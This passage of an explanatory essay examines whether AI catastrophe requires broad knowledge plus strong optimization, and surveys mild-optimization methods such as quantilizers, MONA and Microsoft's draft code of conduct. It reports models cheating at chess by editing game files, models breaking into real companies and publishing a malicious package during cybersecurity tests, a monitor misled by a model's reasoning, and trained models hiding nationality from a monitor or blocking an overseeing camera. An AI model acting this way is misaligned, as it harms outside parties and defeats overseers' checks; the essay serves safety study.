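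Profit doesn't fully explain harmful feeds, because making a feed less harmful doesn't always reduce engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement when they hid hostile posts. Under the alternative rankers that Stray and colleagues tested, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Some of the harm therefore looks like an unintended effect of the score used to rank posts, which a company could fix without losing money if it knew how. A change of owner doesn't explain everything either. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

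A flawed scoring formula also matters more when the search is stronger, as it did for the cleaning-fluid service. If one in 1,000 suitable posts is outrage that outscores everything else, a ranker that chooses from 10 random suitable posts will put outrage at the top of about 1% of feeds. A ranker that chooses from 1,000 will do so in 63% of feeds, even with the same formula and business motives. The experiments on real platforms can't confirm this because they either switched ranking off or changed what it rewarded, and none varied the number of posts the ranker could choose from while keeping the score fixed.

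Courts and regulators have mostly considered the product as a whole. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the EU's Digital Services Act. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications as well as TikTok's highly personalized recommendations. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child.

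Neither result isolates the effect of ranking. Infinite scrolling involves no search, and it would keep some people on an app even if the posts were in chronological order. It probably also makes the ranker more effective, since every post is followed by another chance to hold the user's attention.

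## Would an AI catastrophe need both broad knowledge and strong optimization?

An AI system that took control away from people would probably need broad knowledge, strong optimization, and the means to carry out its plans. Other kinds of catastrophe need less. Someone could use a narrow system to design a weapon, and people could follow a disastrous plan from an AI that can't act at all. Giving a general model a narrow task also isn't much protection. In 2026, several such models broke into real companies' computers while working on narrow test exercises.

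### What taking control would require

To take control from a company or a government, an AI would have to predict how engineers, police officers, banks and other states would respond, which takes broad and fairly accurate knowledge of people and institutions. It would also need strong optimization to find a long series of actions that works even though people resist. A 50-step plan works about 0.5% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of working, and about 61% of the time if each step has a 99% chance. The AI would also need reach, such as money, computers or people willing to do what it asks. The *conjunctive thesis* is that an AI can take control only if it has broad knowledge, strong optimization and reach.

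The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more careful version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His argument is about systems with three properties, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give people significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
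- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

A specialized system could have advanced capability, since being the best at persuasion alone would be enough, but strategic awareness requires broad knowledge. A system has strategic awareness if it could answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power?" about as well as a person could, and uses the same understanding when it plans. Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees, so there is no exact point at which a system's knowledge becomes broad enough to be dangerous.

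On this view, AlphaZero is harmless however well it plays, because winning at Go gives nobody much power and the program has no information about anything off the board. The thesis also implies that AlphaZero would stay harmless if it lost one of its restrictions. If someone connected it to the internet, for example, it would still only choose moves, because it has no representation of anything else it could do there.

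The research group Dovetail hopes to turn this into a way of building safe systems. Its *Domain-limited optimization* proposes that a system could optimize some features of the world as strongly as you like while leaving the rest alone. It compares such a system to electrical wiring. The current in a wire could kill someone, but engineers understand wiring well enough to know that the current will stay in the wire. If they understood optimization equally well, they could use very powerful systems without risking human extinction.

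This is still a hypothesis, and the comparison with electricity is weak because an optimizer with enough knowledge might study its insulation and plan a way through it. Dovetail also notes that some systems may stay within their domain only temporarily, as a ball can rest in a hollow on a hillside until something knocks it out. Such states can last an extremely long time, but people don't understand them well.

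### Solving a problem or changing the world

Joar Skalse points out in *Two senses of “optimizer”* that people use the word for two things. One is a system that solves an optimization problem, such as a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The other is a system that pushes its surroundings towards some outcome. A simple game-playing agent can do this without running any search of its own, if trial and error has taught it which action to take in each situation.

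Skalse thinks some arguments about AI risk confuse the two. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined software that searches for the solution to a problem and becomes sophisticated enough to plan its own search. Its plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. Skalse objects that Bostrom doesn't explain why a better problem-solver would start acting on the world. A computer that solves huge problems quickly is different from one that also tries to stop people from turning it off, and the first might even be better at solving the problems.

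One critic replied that a solver for a formal problem always acts on the world, because it is a physical machine that changes the matter around it. On this view, the boundary around the problem is only a way for engineers to keep those effects within a small region. Skalse accepted that some effects can escape the boundary, but said people should examine how much escapes in each case.

Another commenter described a possible leak in a system that looks for whichever program will solve its problem fastest. A program that got onto the internet, stole money and bought faster hardware might beat every program that only did the calculation. The designers could prevent this by having the system estimate running times with a fixed formula, because extra hardware wouldn't improve the estimate.

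This leak is very unlikely if the system makes random changes to programs, since these would practically never produce a working burglary. It is more plausible if a language model with knowledge of networks and banks writes the programs. Another reader made a similar point about the logical solver. If someone could describe how the world works in a formula, a powerful enough solver could find the actions that would achieve almost any goal. The solver would search the same way as before, but with broader knowledge it could produce plans for changing the world.

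### When the danger is in the plan

A planner that never acts can still cause a catastrophe if someone carries out its plans. In a discussion of CAIS, Shah suggested dividing a long task between two bounded services, one that would think for an hour and write a plan, and another that would carry out the next step. He said this combination wouldn't have the usual dangerous subgoals, such as gaining resources.

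Wei Dai asked why a time limit would stop the planner from proposing a cure for cancer that involved human extinction and deceiving anyone who might prevent it. Shah agreed that he had been wrong, and that the dangerous subgoals would be part of the plan even if the service that wrote it had no such aims. He still felt that having the subgoals only in the plan made the problem easier to deal with, though he couldn't fully explain why. One advantage is that people can read a plan before acting on it, but Wei Dai pointed out that someone in a hurry might skip this step and connect the planner directly to the service that carries out its plans.

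Wentworth makes a more general argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation. He imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He expects most plans near the top to involve gathering power and resources, because these help with almost any hard task. He also expects most ways of gathering them to be bad for people, because a plan that respects everything people value has to meet far more conditions than one that merely works. His argument is about the plans themselves, so it applies even before an AI has chosen one or acted on it.

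This could defeat a careful user. To use invented numbers, suppose one in a million possible plans would cure cancer, and only one in 1,000 of those would avoid terrible side effects. Finding a plan that works takes about 20 bits of optimization, and finding a harmless one takes about 10 more. If a planner selects plans only for whether they work, 99.9% of its suggestions will be harmful. A user who asks for 100 plans has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one harmless plan, and would then have to recognize it.

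The calculation assumes that the planner is equally likely to pick any plan that works. But a language model is trained on human writing, so it tends to suggest plans people would try, such as clinical trials. Wentworth's argument therefore applies best to a planner that searches far beyond familiar ideas, as it might have to if those don't work.

Ngo replied to Wentworth's argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo guessed that it would also fail for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He accepted for the sake of argument that it works for taking over the galaxy. Something other than the argument's structure must therefore determine whether it works for curing cancer.

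One commenter suggested that safety depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while starting a billion-dollar company is hard and involves many people. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter thought even chess would be an unsafe task to give an arbitrarily powerful optimizer, which might drug its grandmaster opponent. Ngo said he was interested in the first AI able to do each task, which might be much less dangerous than the most powerful one imaginable.

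The danger-in-the-plan argument weakens one part of the conjunctive thesis, because people can carry out a plan that the planner couldn't carry out itself. But it doesn't show that a system with narrow knowledge could write a catastrophic plan. Wei Dai's planner would need a great deal of knowledge about the people who might stop it in order to deceive them, and a strong search to find a plan that worked.

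### Could strong but narrow systems do enough?

If narrow systems could do the most important work, people would have less reason to combine broad knowledge with strong optimization. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this in September 2021. Yudkowsky thought the first people to build highly capable AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop others from building an AI that destroys the world. Ngo hoped AI could help with AI safety research before it became good at seizing power.

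Ngo pointed out that chess, Go and protein folding had all turned out to need far less general systems than people had expected. He thought the same might be true of theorem proving, programming and many kinds of science. He also argued that human evolution selected strongly for the pursuit of power and hardly at all for scientific ability, so it should be easier to build an AI that surpasses people at science than one that surpasses them at taking over the world.

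Yudkowsky largely agreed with Ngo about mathematics. He thought it plausible that someone could build a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't an agent, and said he would immediately pursue this approach if a proof could save the world. But he knew of no pivotal act that required only proofs. He considered science more dangerous because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments. Designing an experiment already involves searching for actions that will have particular effects.

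Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. The two skills have so much in common that training a system in one will also give it the other. Ngo thought people might overestimate how closely skills are connected because they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed this can happen, and said someone who didn't know about eyes and ears might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

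Ngo then described a planner that makes plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky thought such a planner might be somewhat safer but would become dangerous, without any internal change, as soon as someone gave it a description of the actual world. That description could have the same format and length as a hypothetical one, so the designers couldn't rely on the planner's structure to keep its plans hypothetical.

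Ngo also suggested training AI systems only on tasks that take hours or days, so that they would lose track of what they were doing over a month. Yudkowsky replied that limits on training don't always apply when a system is used. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens but worked on passages of about 4,000.

In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the tasks Ngo had guessed a safe system could do. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians checked it with several programs. This doesn't resolve the debate, because Yudkowsky had also said in 2021 that an AI might well prove the Riemann hypothesis before AI destroyed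 the world.

But Claude is broader than the narrow theorem prover Ngo had in mind. It has information about people, companies and computer networks as well as prime numbers. A specialized system might have found a proof eventually, but developers have mostly pursued hard mathematics with general models. Making these models better at reasoning may also improve their abilities outside mathematics.

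### Narrow tasks for general models

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior, told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish and let them run commands on the computer hosting the game. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts that reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, often edited the game's files when they were losing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this only after a hint that ordinary play wouldn't work. In Palisade's early results, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and won about 6% of them by cheating.

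The goal was the same as AlphaZero's, to win at chess, and these models were far weaker players. They could cheat because they knew that a computer stores a chess position in a file and could change that file. AlphaZero couldn't have done this however hard it searched, since it could only choose legal moves.

The consequences were more serious in 2026, when models entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The instructions also set no limits on where they could look.

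Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's employees to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site most people use to install Python software. To do this it needed an account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a number before finding a free email service that didn't need one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to get into a company database.

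The model had a narrow objective, to find one piece of text, but it still looked for money and a false identity because they would help. Bostrom's account of software that starts acquiring resources is therefore no longer purely hypothetical, at least for general models that already know how accounts and payments work.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that covered a fourth incident. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. Mythos 5, for example, took the year 2026 on some systems as a sign that those systems were staged. When researchers reran parts of its attack with clearer signs that the targets were real, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

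| Case | What the models did | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's chess test | Edited the game's files | Their reach included the files, and their objective didn't rule out cheating |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that real companies installed | Their test environment was open to the internet, and the task didn't account for harm to outsiders |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | The same limits on reach, and nobody had said which systems were off limits |
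| Anthropic's internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The same limits on reach, although the model stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | The same limits on reach, and it had no working way to stop |
| OpenAI's models | Escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | The limit on reach existed, but the models found a way through it |

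CNN and The Indian Express report that Meta and Google have confirmed their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. Those models likewise had a narrow task but could reach computers outside the test.

OpenAI's case is the most worrying for Dovetail's approach. Anthropic's models used an open connection, so a correctly isolated test would have stopped them, but OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Their reach resulted partly from their search. Designers therefore can't treat limits on reach and limits on optimization power as separate safeguards, because a stronger search may get through a barrier that stops a weaker one.

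Limiting reach was also not a safeguard in an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of actions that the institute hadn't authorized.

These incidents fall well short of an AI taking control. Anthropic found that its models did not pursue anything beyond the exercise, coordinate with other copies or try to hide evidence of what they had done. But the incidents still show that a general model can combine broad knowledge with a long, persistent search while its objective stays narrow.

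The results also depend on how a model tends to behave. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the later Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the software running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behavior. But the difference between them suggests that training can make a model much less likely to cause harm without narrowing its task or knowledge.

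These tests also seem to weaken Shah's hope that people could inspect a plan. Anthropic gave the record of Mythos 5's attack to one of its monitoring systems, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the attack as allowed. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

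### Misuse and slow harm

The claim that an AI catastrophe would need both broad knowledge and strong optimization is about AI systems that take control by themselves. It doesn't apply in the same way when people deliberately use AI to do harm, or when many small harms add up over time.

| Route to catastrophe | Broad knowledge | Strong optimization | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Needed to predict how people will respond | Needed to find plans that work despite resistance | Needed, though a strong system may be able to extend it |
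| Deliberate misuse | The user can provide it | Often needed, but perhaps only in one subject | The user can provide it |
| Slow accumulated harm | Not necessarily needed | Moderate optimization may be enough if it happens often | Needed across many people or institutions |

A 2022 study showed that an AI system may not need broad knowledge to be misused. Researchers took a model that designs drugs and reversed part of its scoring, so it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. In under six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers didn't make any of them. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, the study showed how easily someone could redirect the search, but not whether the new molecules were as toxic as predicted.

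This model didn't need to understand governments or plan an attack, and it could produce only a list of molecules. A person would have to supply the intention, the remaining expertise and the means to make and use a weapon. The conjunctive thesis might therefore still apply to the person and the model together, even though the model alone has only one of the required properties. Narrowing the model's knowledge wouldn't help much, because a drug-design model has to be able to predict toxicity to avoid it.

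General models can also replace some of the expertise that the user would otherwise need. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use Claude for harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attempts fell into seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse. None was a catastrophe, but they show why broad knowledge can increase the risk of misuse even when it isn't strictly necessary. More people could carry out a complicated attack if the same model helped with every step.

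An AI system might cause harm slowly without broad knowledge or a long-term plan. Recommender systems pursue a narrow objective and already affect hundreds of millions of people, although their measured effects on attitudes are small. Such harms would probably become catastrophic only if people kept failing to notice or correct them.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described how this could happen with AI systems that do short, ordinary jobs. Suppose companies reward AI programmers according to whether their software appears to work. This encourages them to write good software, but also to hide faults by altering logs or deleting complaints. When a company discovers the tampering months later, it might train its systems not to do it again. The training could make them honest, or it could give these narrow systems long-term goals by favoring those that look further ahead and tamper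 only when nobody will ever find out.

Christiano guessed there was about a 40% chance that tampering would become a serious problem if developers kept using the methods of the time. One critic replied that a company suffers much of the damage when its own AI falsifies its records, so it has a stronger incentive to solve the problem than a polluter has to cut emissions. That incentive would be less effective if training removed only the tampering that people could detect, because the company would believe it had already solved the problem.

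## Can a system be built to optimize less hard?

Developers often make a system optimize less hard by training it for less time or letting it compare fewer answers. It is much harder to guarantee that a very capable system will keep optimizing weakly, because a system that searches weakly can still build or run one that searches strongly.

A mild optimizer told to paint one car pink would do so and stop, but Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why a small goal isn't enough to make an AI do this. Suppose the AI's score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing to the score. The AI still can't be certain it has succeeded, since the paint might peel or its camera might be faulty. If painting one car gives a 0.999 probability of success, and painting a thousand more raises it to 0.9999, a maximizer will paint the thousand and then look for a way to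 reach 0.99999. As long as using more energy makes success slightly more likely, the AI has a reason to use all the energy it can get.

Uncertainty also removes the limit of about 10 bits that a bounded objective seemed to place on the car painter. A painter that ranks plans by their probability of success will rarely find two exactly equal, so a longer search can keep raising that probability.

Drexler's remedy is to subtract points for effort. If a pink car is worth 1,000 points, raising the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.9 expected points, so a one-point penalty for the extra work would make the AI stop at 0.999. But a maximizer would then search just as hard for ways to reduce the penalty. Arbital describes the same problem with penalties for side effects. An AI told to minimize its impact would try to push the measured impact to zero, and in doing so might find any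 small flaw in the measure. Arbital favors an AI that gets its impact fairly low and leaves it there.

### Satisficing

*Satisficing* means accepting any result that meets a fixed standard. A satisficing car painter might accept any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of producing a pink car. It could then buy a can of paint and ignore the thousand extra cars. But the standard also permits extreme plans, such as turning half the planet into pink cars with a 0.99999999 probability of success.

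The plan a satisficer picks depends on how it searches. If it considers plans in roughly the order a person would and stops at the first acceptable one, it will probably buy the paint. If an internal step ranks the candidates and keeps only the best, the satisficer may behave like a maximizer. Arbital points out that such a step is as easy to include as one that picks a good candidate at random. A satisficer that can rewrite itself might become a maximizer, because a maximizer would also meet its standard.

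### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that makes extreme plans unlikely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work on the *quantilizer*, which she presented at a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, which gives a probability to every possible action. This might be how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer then does three things:

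1. It ranks the actions by its own score.
2. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
3. It picks one of those at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The kept actions had a total probability of q, and now their total is 1. Each is therefore 1/q times as likely as before, while every other action has a probability of zero. This is enough to limit the harm. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) be the harm it would do, which is never negative. Then

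expected harm = Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a), over the kept actions,

which is at most (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a), over all actions.

The second sum is the expected harm of sampling an action from the base distribution, so a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that. The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds however badly the designers wrote the score.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer applies −log₂ 0.01 = 6.6 bits of selection. If an action drawn from the base distribution has a 0.001 probability of causing a disaster, an action chosen by the quantilizer has a probability of at most 0.1. The probability reaches 0.1 only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. If disasters are unrelated to the score, it stays at 0.001.

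| q | Bits of selection | Chance of harm, at most, if the base chance is 1 in 1,000 | The same, if the base chance is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 100% | 10% |

The last column fits the cleaning-fluid service, where one formula in 10,000 was harmful and the score failed to detect it. With best-of-N sampling, harm became almost certain as the number of candidates grew. A quantilizer limits optimization power itself, rather than limiting effort as a penalty on computation does. With q = 0.01, it would have at most a 1% chance of choosing a harmful formula however fast its computer was, because extra computation would only help it rank the formulas more accurately.

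Best-of-100 sampling also can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely. But its choice is on average about 1% of the way down the ranking, compared with 0.5% for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. MIRI reports that quantilizing is optimal among rules with this kind of guarantee. If a rule can multiply each answer's probability by at most 100, it gets the highest average score by applying the full factor to the best answers until their probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

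Arbital interprets the quantilizer as a precaution against an opponent who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, as long as ordinary behavior stays fairly safe on average. Such an opponent could completely spoil an outcome that almost never happens by default, so the best response is to spread probability over many good outcomes rather than rely on a single rare one.

### Where the guarantee gives little protection

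A quantilizer's base distribution limits how safe it can be. If the base is what a careful employee would do, a hundredfold increase in harm might be tolerable. But if the base were Claude Mythos 5's behavior, the quantilizer would have no useful guarantee in Anthropic's recreated cybersecurity exercise, where the model did severe harm in most runs.

A base that includes every possible plan is no better. In the earlier example about curing cancer, a quantilizer with this base would need a q of about one in a million to find a cure reliably, and 99.9% of its plans would still be harmful.

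Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) say in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper about training safer agents, that the base distribution and q are both difficult to choose. A language model is a natural candidate for the base, since it already assigns a probability to everything it might write. A program could sample 1,000 answers from the model and pick one at random from the best ten, which would roughly make it a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Training a model to quantilize without this external procedure is harder, and a proponent of risk-averse AI called it an open problem in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter. That proponent instead suggests an AI that values each further gain less than the one before, though such an AI would still be a maximizer.

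MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a fraud takes five steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance under the base distribution, so the whole fraud has a chance of one in a quadrillion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make each step at most 100 times more likely. If it chooses each step separately, it could raise the chance of each to 1 in 10 and the chance of the whole fraud to 1 in 100,000, which is 10 billion times higher than under the base distribution.

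The designers could have the quantilizer choose the whole sequence at once, which would restore the limit of 100. It would then have only 6.6 bits for the entire sequence, an average of 0.07 bits per decision over 100 decisions, so unless a few of the decisions matter far more than the rest, the system will do little better than its base.

Quantilizers are also bad at tasks that ordinary actions almost never achieve. If one ordinary attempt in a million succeeds, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will succeed at most once in 10,000 tries. Making q small enough for reliable success would raise the limit on expected harm to a million times that of ordinary actions. A better base distribution can help, such as a language model that knows how to program, which writes useful programs far more often than a random generator does. Arbital raises the concern that, in the long run, a quantilizer would tend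 to choose policies that fall short of a very good future if such a future is unlikely by default.

### Limits that developers already use

Developers often train language models with a *KL penalty*, which reduces the average score by β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. This discourages the model from moving far from its original behavior, but it limits individual answers less strictly than a quantilizer does. Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by an amount proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If one answer scores 10β points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's therefore grows by a factor of about 22,000.

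This matters when a reward model makes rare but enormous errors. In the earlier example, a badly overrated answer went from appearing once in 100 million attempts to once in 1,000, with almost no KL divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could produce that answer at most once in a million attempts. Farquhar and colleagues add that KL divergence doesn't directly measure how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise a model's behavior is. They also think the right penalty is hard to choose if nobody can tell when the model is cheating.

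Early stopping has a similar problem. Developers want to stop training just before the results get worse, but they can't tell from the proxy score when that is. They therefore need another measure of quality, such as occasional judgments by people who didn't help train the reward model. If those people miss a harm, the developers won't know that they should have stopped.

Capping the number of candidates is simpler, but the best cap varies by task, as it did for the robot arm with a flawed verifier. Huang and colleagues' cautious selection rule doesn't require an exact cap.

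A cap on run time limits what an agent can do in one attempt, but as algorithms and computers improve, an agent can do more optimization in the same hour. A cap can also prevent valuable work. A one-day limit would have cut off both Anthropic's attack on HAWK and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Training for the next step only

Some reward hacking takes several steps, with an early action making it easier to get a high score later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this by crediting each action with the rewards that follow. Farquhar and colleagues' method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

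An experiment with MONA used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to write tests for a program and then write the program itself. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The score for writing tests counted a tenth as much as the score for passing them.

Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests are both correct, so either set earns 0.1 points. The program then earns another 0.6 points if it passes 60% of the thorough tests, or 1 point if it passes all of the trivial ones, for totals of 0.7 and 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favors the trivial tests. MONA doesn't, because it trains the model to write tests using only the 0.1 points that either set earns.

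With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that bad programs could pass. It scored high in training but low on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote better programs. This pattern held on average over ten runs of each method.

In another experiment, the same kind of model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

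The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA got about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

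The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. An agent trained with MONA didn't do this. When the agent optimized over a longer period, it became better at the task and more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's judgments were less accurate, the agent needed a longer period to do well, but in some settings it still did well without blocking the camera.

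MONA stops working if the overseer judges actions by their results. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what a frozen copy of the loan model decided after reading each summary. The model being trained soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. MONA also can't prevent one-step cheating, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. It shortens the period that counts towards success in training, which is part of objective breadth, but doesn't weaken the search for the best single step.

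### Permission to fail

Another approach is to make failure an acceptable outcome. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers Microsoft's own MAI models. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, explains that a model must fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Autonomous work must also have an agreed stopping point, after which the model needs new authorization to continue.

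Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI counts any violation as a failure. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) describes this rule as a response to concerns that AI can go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. Mythos 5, for example, published malicious software to find one piece of text. Under Microsoft's draft, a model in that position should give up. The model also needs a way to give up, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 lacked when its attempt to abort a task failed.

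The rule changes which outcomes rank highest but doesn't by itself weaken the search. A model could still search very hard for a method that technically complies with the code. A strict maximizer that treated any violation as worse than any failure would refuse a useful task to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a rule, or use enormous resources to reduce that chance. Language models don't maximize so strictly, so the rule's effect will depend on how Microsoft trains them. The agreed stopping point is closer to mild optimization because it limits effort directly.

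The draft is untested, since Microsoft isn't using it in training yet. Hennis notes that it doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, and that Microsoft calls it a guide to intended behavior, not a guarantee. Microsoft plans a revised version to guide its models from 2027. The company also wants to limit breadth. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes its aim as very advanced systems that tend to be specific to one domain and aren't highly autonomous.

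### Could a mild system use a strong one?

The main objection to all these methods is that a mild system might build or call a strong optimizer. A weak chess player can beat the world champion with little effort by running Stockfish. Similarly, an AI allowed only a little effort might use it to start another AI with no such limit. Arbital compares this to a clever person who gets tired of a job and builds a machine to do it. Designers can't simply forbid a system to create anything that optimizes, because even a thermostat optimizes to some degree.

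In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) expect very powerful agents to be the product of strong optimization, because the practical ways of building them tend to involve it and because agents that are powerful enough would probably optimize themselves. Developers might get a powerful system without strong optimization by running well-understood algorithms on a lot of computing power, but they would then have to prevent it from modifying itself or creating other agents.

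MIRI replies that a quantilizer has less reason than a satisficer to delegate. Building a maximizer is a good way for a satisficer to meet a fixed standard, but not for a quantilizer to pick at random from the best 1% of ordinary actions. If people would build a maximizer in only one case in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so in at most one case in 10,000.

This reply is weaker when delegation is common. Programmers routinely run optimization software, and AI agents now routinely start other agents. If an agent's base distribution includes calling a strong optimizer 5% of the time, the limit of 100 times the base probability allows it to do so every time. Designers would have to remove such calls from the base distribution or ensure that everything the agent could call was safe.

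Arbital suggests counting the optimization power of anything a system creates towards the system's own limit. A mild system could then create other systems only if they were equally mild. Microsoft's draft code contains a simpler version of this rule. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that any AI system to which a model delegates work must operate under at least the same safety limits and obey instructions to shut down. The draft also forbids models to expand their own goals. A company can enforce the delegation rule for agents it runs itself, but would find it harder to check what happens when its agent hires an outside service. Measuring optimization power in bits would be harder still, because the number depends on what would have happened without the system.

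### The cost in performance

A mild optimizer gives up some of its score, and a competitor that searches harder may beat it. The loss is small if many solutions are nearly as good as the best one, as when painting a car, but large if the best solutions are rare and much better than the rest. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because the overseer wouldn't approve of it.

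Requiring human approval can also be slow. In a discussion on Arbital about AI that takes short tasks from people, one participant argued that consulting a person on every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. If people needed AI advice to make those decisions, and the advising systems needed human decisions in turn, the work could grow exponentially. The other participant thought this undervalued the safety benefit, because an AI that tries to avoid large effects and asks about the ones it expects seemed much easier to build than one that can always predict what people would consider harmful.

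But a lower score in training doesn't always mean worse results. The programs written with MONA scored lower on the training measure but were better programs. When the score is faulty, some of the points a mild optimizer gives up don't reflect better results. Mild optimization sacrifices quality mainly on tasks with accurate scores, such as chess or proofs that a computer can check. On those tasks, a strong search is also least likely to exploit an error in the score.

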